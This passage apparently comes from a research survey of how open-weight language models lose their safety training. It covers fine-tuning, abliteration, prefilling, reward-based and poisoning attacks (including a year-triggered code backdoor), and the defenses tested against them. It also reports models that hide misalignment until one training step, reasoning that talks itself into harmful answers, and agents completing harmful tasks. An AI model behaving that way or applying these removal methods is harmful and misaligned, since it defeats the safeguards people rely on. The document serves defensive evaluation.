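The developers of TAR had already found that LoRA fine-tuning broke it, but their main result was an average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model's score at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%. The defense would look almost completely successful, although an attacker needs only one of the two attacks that worked.

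### Knowledge that the defenses left behind

RepNoise and TAR both aimed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has lost some knowledge, training it on data without that knowledge shouldn't bring it back. RepNoise failed this test in two attacks, each using 100 examples that contained nothing harmful. One attack used identity conversations like those of 2023, and the other used Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected because they weaken safety. A model protected with TAR recovered most of its WMDP score after training on the data TAR's developers had used to preserve its harmless abilities.

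Qi and colleagues raised the WMDP score of the first published version of TAR without any fine-tuning. They asked the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answers from the replies. The score rose from about 25% to more than 45%. The original test had checked only which answer letter had the highest probability as the model's first token, so a model that had just stopped opening with the right letter could pass.

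TAR's developers then found biology texts in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities and released a corrected version. The corrected model no longer improved when the prompt format changed, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Compared with the original Llama 3 8B, its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology, with compliance rising from 4.3% to 18.8% on the benchmark from the 2023 attacks. MMLU showed much less of the damage, falling only from 65.7% to 55.0%.

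### Attacks without training

RepNoise and TAR had failed against variations on fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a defended model at all. They tested TAR and SEAM, a defense that trains a model so that learning harmful answers damages its ordinary abilities. They used two attacks, abliteration, which removes the refusal direction, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of a compliant answer.

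The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Safety training | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
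| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on two of the three sets. This makes sense because its trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient, and abliteration follows no gradient. TAR resisted abliteration clearly better than SEAM on all three. The table shows the same difference in smaller Llama models, measured by abliteration's success rate on BeaverTails.

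| Safety training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 59% | 85% |
| SEAM | 38% | 41% | 73% |
| TAR | 16% | 22% | 26% |

On the smaller SEAM models, abliteration and prefilling together worked much better than either alone, reaching 61% at 1 billion parameters and 80% at 3 billion.

These rates are higher than a single edited model would reach, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 differently edited versions and counted a request as successful if any version complied. They also tested a single version, chosen beforehand using a separate set of requests. Against SEAM, that version succeeded on 84% of AdvBench and 58% of BeaverTails but only 8% of HarmBench. Ten versions were enough to reach at least 70% on all three. Against TAR on BeaverTails, one version succeeded 6% of the time, barely more than with no attack.

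TAR had an advantage in these tests, but its size is uncertain. The paper reports two results, 33% and 77%, for what it describes as the same full search against TAR on HarmBench. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests with TAR, 98% with SEAM and 99% with ordinary training.

TAR also made the model less capable, with an MMLU score of 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for ordinary training. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from a weaker model writing less useful harmful answers, but Kuo and colleagues didn't separate this effect from actual resistance. They trained their own TAR models with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while TAR's developers used 64 steps for their refusal version, so the original recipe might do better.

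Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) is a partial remedy that simulates abliteration during training. At each training step, ART removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, then changes the original so that harmful answers become less probable in the edited copy. On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% when added to ordinary training, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Adding ART to ordinary training also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 11%.

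On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR gave the best balance, with success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration. Training against one attack seems to protect mainly against that attack, and an attacker can choose whichever attack still works best.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports similar failures in three other models, including a Llama 3.2 1B model with a self-destruction defense and SafeLM, whose developers built safety into pretraining. Malicious system prompts with prefilling substantially raised harmful response rates, as did removing the refusal direction.

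### Training for longer

An attacker can also keep fine-tuning for longer. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses into four mathematical templates, then tested whether six of the defenses would hold under continued training: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning, which they adapted from removing biology knowledge to preserving refusals. They applied each defense to Llama 2-Chat 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B, and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way.

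Each attack used 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and lasted three epochs. At 21 points during training, the researchers measured harmfulness on 1,000 requests and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions. The StrongREJECT judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful each answer was for the harmful request. The researchers plotted harmfulness and ability against the amount of training and called the result a cost curve.

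In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama 2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its ability score rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. On Llama 3.1 at the same rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

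"More harmful than at release" is a low bar for an attack, and a rise of 0.022 would hardly interest an attacker. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. A cost curve makes it possible to express this as a multiplier:

cost multiplier = T_defended / T_undefended

Here T is the amount of training needed to push a model past a chosen level of harmfulness while keeping its ability acceptable. If an undefended model passes that level after 200 updates and a defended one after 1,000, the defense has multiplied T by five. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, which suggests that most of these defenses increase T only by a small factor.

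VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception. The model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA had lowered the model's ability before the attack, to 42.5% compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and the attack at the highest learning rate reduced it further to 37.8%. Few publishers would accept such a large loss of ability in a general-purpose model.

Other runs made the model harmful but also less capable. Qwen3 with VAA reached a harmfulness of 0.363, then fell back to 0.241 at the highest learning rate. Its ability score dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing gives on four-choice questions, so the attack mostly failed. Zephyr with CTRAP lost much less ability and ended at a harmfulness of 0.521.

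Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed, so these curves have the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in earlier work. They also chose some defense settings using the same ability questions that appear in the results. VAA on Zephyr might fail if an attacker trained for longer than the three epochs tested. The curves may also overstate how much training an attacker needs, because every measurement comes from a run planned to last three epochs, and someone planning a short attack would choose a different schedule.

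### Tampering as a way to evaluate models

Researchers can also use these attacks to test models that have no special defense. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that evaluators who only write prompts find a lower limit on what a model might do. They draw a comparison with engineering, where a building must withstand loads well above those it will carry in use. They say Meta's published testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release included no attacks that modified the models.

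Che and colleagues tried eight ways of making Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, saved several versions from each, and attacked all of them with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. Tampering here includes fine-tuning, deleting weights and changing the model's internal activations. They rated each version before the attacks with

S = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / (W(M) − 0.25)

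The unlearning score S is based on how far a model's score on the WMDP biology questions falls after unlearning, minus the fall in its general ability, which is a weighted average of three tests. This difference is divided by the fall in the biology score that would reduce the model to guessing. A perfect S is 1, meaning that the model guesses on the biology questions and has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting, which disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, lowered the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.01, so S = (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered the biology score to 0.28 but also lowered general ability by 0.38, so its S was 0.09.

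The table gives WMDP scores for four of the eight methods, including the result of the most successful attack of each kind. It also gives each method's conversation score, out of 10, from before the attacks.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
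| ELM (erases selected knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting did very well against prompt attacks, but tampering with the model restored most of what the method had hidden. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. TAR resisted tampering best, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. Qi and colleagues had recovered much more from TAR, with best scores above 60%, by repeating the developers' own attacks with different random seeds. The two groups may have attacked different versions of the model, so their figures may not be directly comparable.

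The success of fine-tuning attacks also helped predict how well prompt attacks would work, including attacks the defenders hadn't trained against. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack, so evaluators could use it as a cautious estimate of how well future jailbreaks would work, even on a closed model. All of these models came from Llama 3 8B and were tested only on biology, so the relationship may not hold for other models or subjects.

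Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, offer a standard set of attacks and measurements. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searched 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. The score for a model is the worst result that leaves it useful:

H_worst = max H(a, s), over all attacks a and settings s with C(a, s) ≥ 0.9 C₀

H is the StrongREJECT score after the attack, C is the score on a harder version of MMLU, and C₀ is that score before the attack. If a model's MMLU score starts at 40%, an attack that reduces it to 35% doesn't count, however harmful the answers look. Without this limit, some attacked models appeared very harmful but may have lost the ability to give practical help.

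The worst score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses, including TAR and representation rerouting. Hossain and colleagues used the developers' weights for these, so a poor reimplementation can't explain the result. Taking the maximum over hundreds of attempts favors the attacker, but a real attacker can do the same.

They measured ability with 560 questions from one exam. When that score fell by at least 10%, scores on instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. The exam is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the other tests, but a single exam can miss cases like TAR's collapse in mathematics after a moderate fall on MMLU.

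Few developers publish tests like these. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the makers of leading open-weight models thoroughly test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reported that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models still included no tampering evaluations.

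### What a sound test needs

Together, these studies suggest that a test of a defense should repeat each attack with several random seeds, search over training settings and programs, and report the worst result as well as the average. It should continue past the amount of fine-tuning that the defender trained against, and show how the results change along the way for both the defended model and an undefended one under the same attack. It should measure the model's abilities in several ways, before the attack to find what the defense has damaged and afterwards to find whether the attacker still has a useful model. It should also include abliteration, prefilling and changes of prompt format, since these can take fewer resources than any fine-tuning.

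Evaluators also have to study each defense and design an attack against it. A fixed benchmark can't fully replace this, because a new defense may disrupt every attack in the benchmark and still have a simple weakness. Qi and colleagues found TAR's weakness by plotting the training error and seeing it spike in the first steps.

None of the studies meets the whole standard. Qi and colleagues repeated their attacks but did not test them at increasing budgets, while Zloczower and colleagues increased the budgets without repeating the attacks. Kuo and colleagues covered attacks without training, but on models they had defended themselves. The studies' agreement is still persuasive because their methods have different flaws. The evidence is strongest for TAR, RepNoise and the six defenses in the cost curves, and weaker for predicting how well other defenses work when nobody but their inventors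 has tested them.

### The value of raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that progress on tamper resistance is tractable. The abstract of its published version claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, a lower figure than 5,000 and closer to what outsiders have found. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues in which inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but independent testers could confirm several hundred at best. That is still far more than the five steps that undid Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023.

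Qi and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that current defenses may make attacks harder for some adversaries, and that protection against accidental damage would also be progress. They compare defenses to safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can judge whether that is enough. An equivalent claim for a model would name the attacks, the amount of training and the ability that remains afterward.

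The harder problem for the cost argument is that attackers can choose the cheapest method that works. Suppose fine-tuning and abliteration each cost $5, and a defense raises the cost of fine-tuning to $500. Removing the model's refusals still costs $5, because the attacker can use abliteration. A defender can raise several costs at once, since TAR impeded abliteration in most of the tests by Kuo and colleagues, and adding ART impeded it further. But even a large proportional increase may matter little when the original cost is a few dollars, and one person can pay the higher cost and share the modified model.

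Defenders have also started to test their own methods more rigorously. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* evaluates PATCHER, a defense that trains against longer simulated attacks. It repeats the main experiments with five random seeds and includes attackers who change their methods. Resistance improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, but the gains then diminished. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Increasing the defender's budget may therefore not be enough if the attacker's budget also increases.

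PATCHER also made the model more resistant to adversarial prompts, which is useful even if a determined attacker can undo the defense. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it reduced the success rate of GCG, which adds machine-optimized text to a prompt, from 53.5% to 15.0%, and that of PAIR, which automatically rewrites a request until the model complies, from 95.5% to 53.5%. Most people who misuse an open model through a chat service never touch its weights, so a defense that fails every durability test could still make the model harder for them to misuse.

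## How model size and type change the weakness, 2024 to 2026

Most of the attacks and defenses so far involved text-only chat models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Developers also release models that are many times larger, and models that write out their reasoning, read images or carry out tasks on a computer. An attack that works on a small chat model may work better or worse on these models, and may produce a more dangerous result.

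### Whether larger models learn harm faster

*Poisoning* a model means mixing a small amount of bad data into its training set. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. But the errors were wrong sentiment labels, which have little to do with refusing dangerous requests, and the experiment used only one family of models.

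Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much broader test on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were bad. One set mixed harmful question-and-answer pairs into text from books. Another mixed in hostile answers about Joe Biden. The last contained programming tasks in which the code was safe if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and flawed if it gave 2025, which is a backdoor. Bowen and colleagues scored each model's bad behavior from 0 to 1 and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then fitted

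learned score = αₛ + β log N + a constant for each share of bad data

where N is the number of parameters. Each series s has its own constant αₛ, so β compares large and small models within a series. The table gives β after five epochs. The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if size made no difference.

| Bad data | β | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
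| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is the natural one, a model with ten times as many parameters learns about 0.15 more on the harmful-answer scale. That effect is moderate, and one series, Gemma 2, contradicted it, with larger models learning less harm than smaller ones. Even after a statistical correction for having singled out this series, the probability that its trend for harmful answers was real was 96%. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to corrupt. Without Gemma 2, the size effect was significant for all three datasets in nearly every epoch, but excluding the only contrary series makes the trend look more regular than it is.

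The score also combines whether the model refuses with how specific and convincing its answer is. A larger model usually writes better answers once it stops refusing, so β could be positive even if large and small models lost their refusals equally fast. Bowen and colleagues don't know whether larger models learn anything from fewer examples or lose their safety training more easily. They propose checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful behaviors than for harmless ones.

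### Willingness and ability

A model gives useful harmful help on a share w × k of harmful requests, where w is the share it tries to answer and k is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose fine-tuning raises w from 0.02 to 0.95 in both a small model with k = 0.3 and a large model with k = 0.6. Both have lost their refusals to the same degree, but the large model gives useful harmful help on 57% of harmful requests and the small one on 29%.

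The results in *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) roughly fit this picture. Size hardly affected the models' willingness to answer harmful requests. After the same attack, Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had harmful scores of 45.8% and 45.0% on HarmBench, and the larger model was at most 6 points ahead on StrongREJECT, another set of requests. Size did affect the models' ability. On a version of the WMDP exam on hazardous subjects, rewritten to give each question an openly malicious purpose, the smaller model answered 50.0% correctly and the larger 65.3%, compared with about 15% for either model before the attack.

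How easily an attacker can remove refusals may depend more on a model's safety training than on its size. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) applied abliteration to the cybersecurity refusals of 24 models with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The refusal rate fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, the largest, and not at all in the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. Models whose developers had used DPO-type preference training lost a median of about 30 points, while those trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lost 5 to 8. These results are evidence against a simple rule about size, but they are weaker evidence about training methods. Developers choose a method along with their data and architecture, so a difference between methods may be a difference between developers. A model's refusal rate also can't fall far if it was low before abliteration.

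Other attacks seem to need, or benefit from, a larger model. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in one language and triggered in another failed entirely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier research had found that it transferred almost perfectly in larger models. Bowen and colleagues cite a finding that safety training is worse at removing backdoors from larger models. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review, describes work by Bakman and colleagues on models that pass every safety test but become severely misaligned after a single harmless training step. The capacity for this hidden behavior grew with model size.

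Larger models may learn harm faster, but the measured effect is modest and there are clear exceptions. There is firmer evidence that the same attack produces a more dangerous result in a more capable model. Emergent misalignment also depends on training length, not just model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before the misalignment develops, so stopping training early can avoid it.

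### Models that write out their reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps before its answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of one, DeepSeek-R1, along with smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. In *The dark deep side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) attacked the smaller model based on Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 240 harmful examples. The share of 100 harmful requests that it fulfilled rose from 2% to 96%. The same attack raised the share from 8% to 78% for Mistral 7B, an ordinary chat model.

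Before the attack, the reasoning model usually identified a harmful request in its first reasoning steps and refused, though the visible reasoning sometimes included harmful details that the final answer left out. After the attack, its reasoning rarely mentioned safety, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. The model sometimes adopted a professional role, such as biomedical researcher, and reasoned in that role.

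Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They concluded that the automated judge missed many harmful answers, so they read every answer themselves. The choice of comparison model is a larger problem, because Mistral 7B differs from the DeepSeek model in much more than reasoning. Some of Mistral's failures came from misunderstanding the request, not from refusing it. Llama 3.1 8B would have been a better control, and it lost its refusals as thoroughly as the DeepSeek model when Zhang and colleagues attacked it. The tests differ, but the similar results give little reason to think that reasoning made the DeepSeek model easier to attack, though it may have made the answers more detailed.

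Harmless reasoning training can also weaken safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after such training, use their own reasoning to justify answering requests they would otherwise refuse, without any adversarial prompt. The paper attributes this to a general increase in compliance and to reasoning steps that make a request seem less harmful than it is.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the damage and how repairing it affected accuracy. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from it, and then trained the reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples. In one version, every example had the same short piece of reasoning and a direct refusal, while the examples in the other, called SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The accuracy in the table is the average of three mathematics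 and science tests.

| Model | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this cost as

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

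where J is reasoning performance, θ₀ the weights before safety training and θ the weights afterwards. If Δ is negative, its size is the safety tax. In the table the tax is 30.9 points for the short refusals and 7.1 for SafeChain. One possible reason for the difference is that examples with a fixed, brief piece of reasoning teach the model to think less about everything.

The safety tax varied between models. A DeepSeek model made from the same Qwen model lost only 1.0 point on one test after SafeChain training, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning, but its harmful score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third reasoning model lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a small amount of safety reasoning data repaired its models while preserving their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement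 in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other attempts, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues saw. The tax therefore seems to depend on the safety data and the training method. *SAVeR²* proposes training on rewards that a program can check, with moderately difficult examples.

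### Training with a reward instead of answers

OpenAI, Amazon and the company Thinking Machines all offer hosted reinforcement fine-tuning, according to Feng and colleagues. The customer uploads a scoring rule instead of example answers. In GRPO, which stands for group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training pushes the probability of answer i up or down in proportion to

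Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, R̄ is the average reward of all the answers to that prompt and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose that a scoring rule favors compliance, and that a model refuses three times, earning −1 each time, and partly complies once, earning +1. The average is −0.5 and σ is 0.87, so the compliant answer gets a push of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58. If all four answers were refusals with the same reward, there would be nothing to push toward.

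In supervised fine-tuning, the uploaded file contains the harmful answers, so a provider can screen them before training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes the harmful answers during training, so the provider has to check the prompts, the scoring rule and the answers as they appear. The prompts can still reveal an attack, and Feng and colleagues used openly harmful ones.

They compared this attack with supervised training on the same 4,000 harmful questions. Each took under an hour on the same two GPUs. They found that fewer than 100 reward-based updates were enough to overcome most models' safety training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

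| Training | Harmful score (HarmBench) | School mathematics | Malicious expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 22.8% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, medium | 38.3% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, high | 44.0% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reward-based | 45.0% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

The supervised attack could make the model comply with harmful requests only by reducing its general ability, while the reinforcement learning attack made it comply and kept it capable. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which also did less damage than answers written by others in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues. But supervised attacks don't always reduce ability this much. GPT-4 kept nearly all of its general ability in the 2023 attack, so the large losses here may partly come from the particular training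 answers and settings.

#### TokenBuncher

Reinforcement learning needs variety in the answers, as the example with four refusals shows. TokenBuncher, the defense proposed by Feng and colleagues, removes that variety from answers to harmful requests. It measures variety by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum taken over all possible next tokens. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Feng and colleagues prove that the attacker's gradient can be no larger than a constant times √H, so this change would lower the limit by a factor of about 3.5.

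Training directly for low entropy cut the harmful score of the attacked 7B model only from 45.0% to 40.5%. The model still gave varied answers to some unfamiliar requests, which the attacker's reward could amplify. TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning to reward low entropy on harmful requests, because this method exposes the model to more of its own unusual answers. A second reward keeps the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original ones.

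Low entropy alone has another weakness. The refusal token takes nearly all the probability, but the tokens behind it keep their old order, so a harmful one comes next as soon as the refusal weakens. TokenBuncher scrambles that order by also minimizing, at each position,

−(1 − λ) log p(y*) − λ Σ z_y log p(y)

Here y* is the safe token, the sum runs over all other tokens, and the z_y are random weights that add up to 1. With λ = 0.01, the safe token keeps about 99% of the probability and the rest is split randomly among the other tokens. An attacker who pushes probability away from the refusal then mostly gets gibberish.

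The table shows Qwen2.5 7B with each defense. The mathematics scores come from before the attack.

| Defense | Harmful score after reward-based attack | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 89.4% |
| RepNoise | 48.5% | 77.0% |
| CTRAP | 34.5% | 60.2% |
| Booster | 38.3% | 69.0% |
| SEAM | 42.5% | 36.4% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.8% | 87.6% |

The older defenses' failure is not surprising, because they were designed for supervised attacks and Feng and colleagues ran them with default settings. TokenBuncher kept the harmful score below 2% against four reinforcement learning algorithms in three models. The score stayed at about 3% or less when the attacker trained for longer or tried to raise the entropy, but reached about 14% when the attacker's questions differed from the ones the defender had used. Against an attacker who starts with supervised harmful training, Feng and colleagues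 pair TokenBuncher with SEAM and report that the attack then ruins the model's usefulness. Their four groups of adaptive attacks cover the optimization, data, objective and order of training, but not direct weight edits such as abliteration, which SEAM resisted poorly. TokenBuncher's inventors ran all these tests themselves, and the record of other defenses is a reason to wait for independent tests.

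### Models that read images

Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting an image-processing component to a chat model and fine-tuning the combination on questions about pictures. This can be a form of benign fine-tuning, and in 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, such data weakened Llama 2-Chat's refusals about as much as everyday instructions did.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with safety training examples, described as the first of its kind for vision-language models. A developer can mix it into the training that adds image input or use it afterwards to repair the model. The paper reports that both methods made models much safer while keeping them helpful, whether the developer trained all the weights or only a LoRA add-on. The goal was to match the safety of text-only models in standard situations, and the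 paper says more sophisticated attacks might still succeed. The price of GPT-4V, the OpenAI model used to prepare the data, limited the size of the set.

Further training may undo a repair of this kind. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which safety fell again when developers trained multimodal models to reason.

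### Models that act

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by clicking through websites or running code. It can do harm through its actions, such as spreading misinformation or deleting files, without ever writing an offensive sentence. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned five models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation or programming. The table shows six of their eight before-and-after comparisons.

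| Model and task | Benign tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
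| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Refusal counts alone are misleading for Qwen on the web. After fine-tuning, it refused 8 of 63 harmful tasks, up from 2, but completed 36, up from 9. The original model had neither refused nor finished the other 52, probably because it was a poor web agent, so much of the added harm came from greater skill. On code, Llama's skill score didn't change, but it refused less and did more harm. GPT-4o mini's refusals hardly fell, so greater skill probably explains most of its increase in harm.

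Guard models, separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, caught little of this. With LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard as the only defense, the tuned Llama and Gemini code agents refused only 12% to 27% of harmful tasks. Guard models are trained mostly on conversations, and a harmful command can look much like an ordinary one.

Hahm and colleagues' defense, PING, starts the agent's response with a sentence that encourages it to check for harm. Starting with "I can't" made the Llama web agent refuse every harmful task but cut its success on benign ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING has a language model propose 100 openings over 20 rounds and keeps the one that scores best overall on refusing harmful tasks and completing benign ones. Refusals rose by an average of 68 points on the web and 45 points on code, while success on benign tasks fell by less than 2 points. The tuned Gemini agent refused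 69.5% of harmful tasks with PING and 80.8% with PING and WildGuard together. Protection was much weaker for the Llama code agent, which still accepted about 61% of harmful tasks with both. PING does not change the model's weights, so it protects a hosted agent but not one whose user controls how its responses begin.

Removing bad actions from an agent's training data may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained agents on synthetic task records from a model instructed to misbehave. Deleting the harmful actions from the records did not remove the resulting misalignment. The paper suggests that traces of the misalignment may remain in the choice of tools or the order of steps, but does not show which. Scores on standard safety tests worsened about equally in all the tuned models, including those trained on benign records, so the tests couldn't identify the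 misaligned agents.

### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. Xu and colleagues attacked one reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, and the main TokenBuncher results come from models with 3 to 8 billion. Liu and colleagues tested Surgery, their 2026 defense, on models with 8 to 14 billion. The safety tax figures come from three 32-billion-parameter models derived from the same model. Bowen and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion parameters. The trillion-parameter result for Kimi K2 comes from editing weights, not from training.

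There is less public evidence on closed models, and it is older. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, and Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all announced in 2024. Developers can test larger models themselves. Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to bring out the greatest harm it could from its open-weight gpt-oss models when it released them in 2025. None of these experiments fine-tuned a frontier model from 2026, so applying their results to one requires extrapolating across size and training method. The size results suggest an attacker who succeeded would gain more from such a model, but differences between safety training methods make it hard to predict how much work the attack would take.

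## Screening and monitoring in hosted fine-tuning services, 2023 to 2026

A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can also look for misuse and stop it. It knows which account sent the data, can read that data, can test the finished model before the customer uses it, and handles every later request to the model.

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it screened training data with its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and a second system based on GPT-4. The attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that autumn gave providers a reason to test the tuned models too. On May 21, 2024, AliciaFrame (2024) announced on Microsoft's Tech Community blog that Azure, the company's cloud service, would automatically evaluate both the training data and the tuned models' outputs. When GPT-4o fine-tuning arrived in August 2024, OpenAI said it continuously ran automated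 safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them.

### The layers at OpenAI and Microsoft

The table summarizes what the two companies have documented for each layer.

| Layer | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | No new organizations since May 2026 | Separate permissions for training and deploying |
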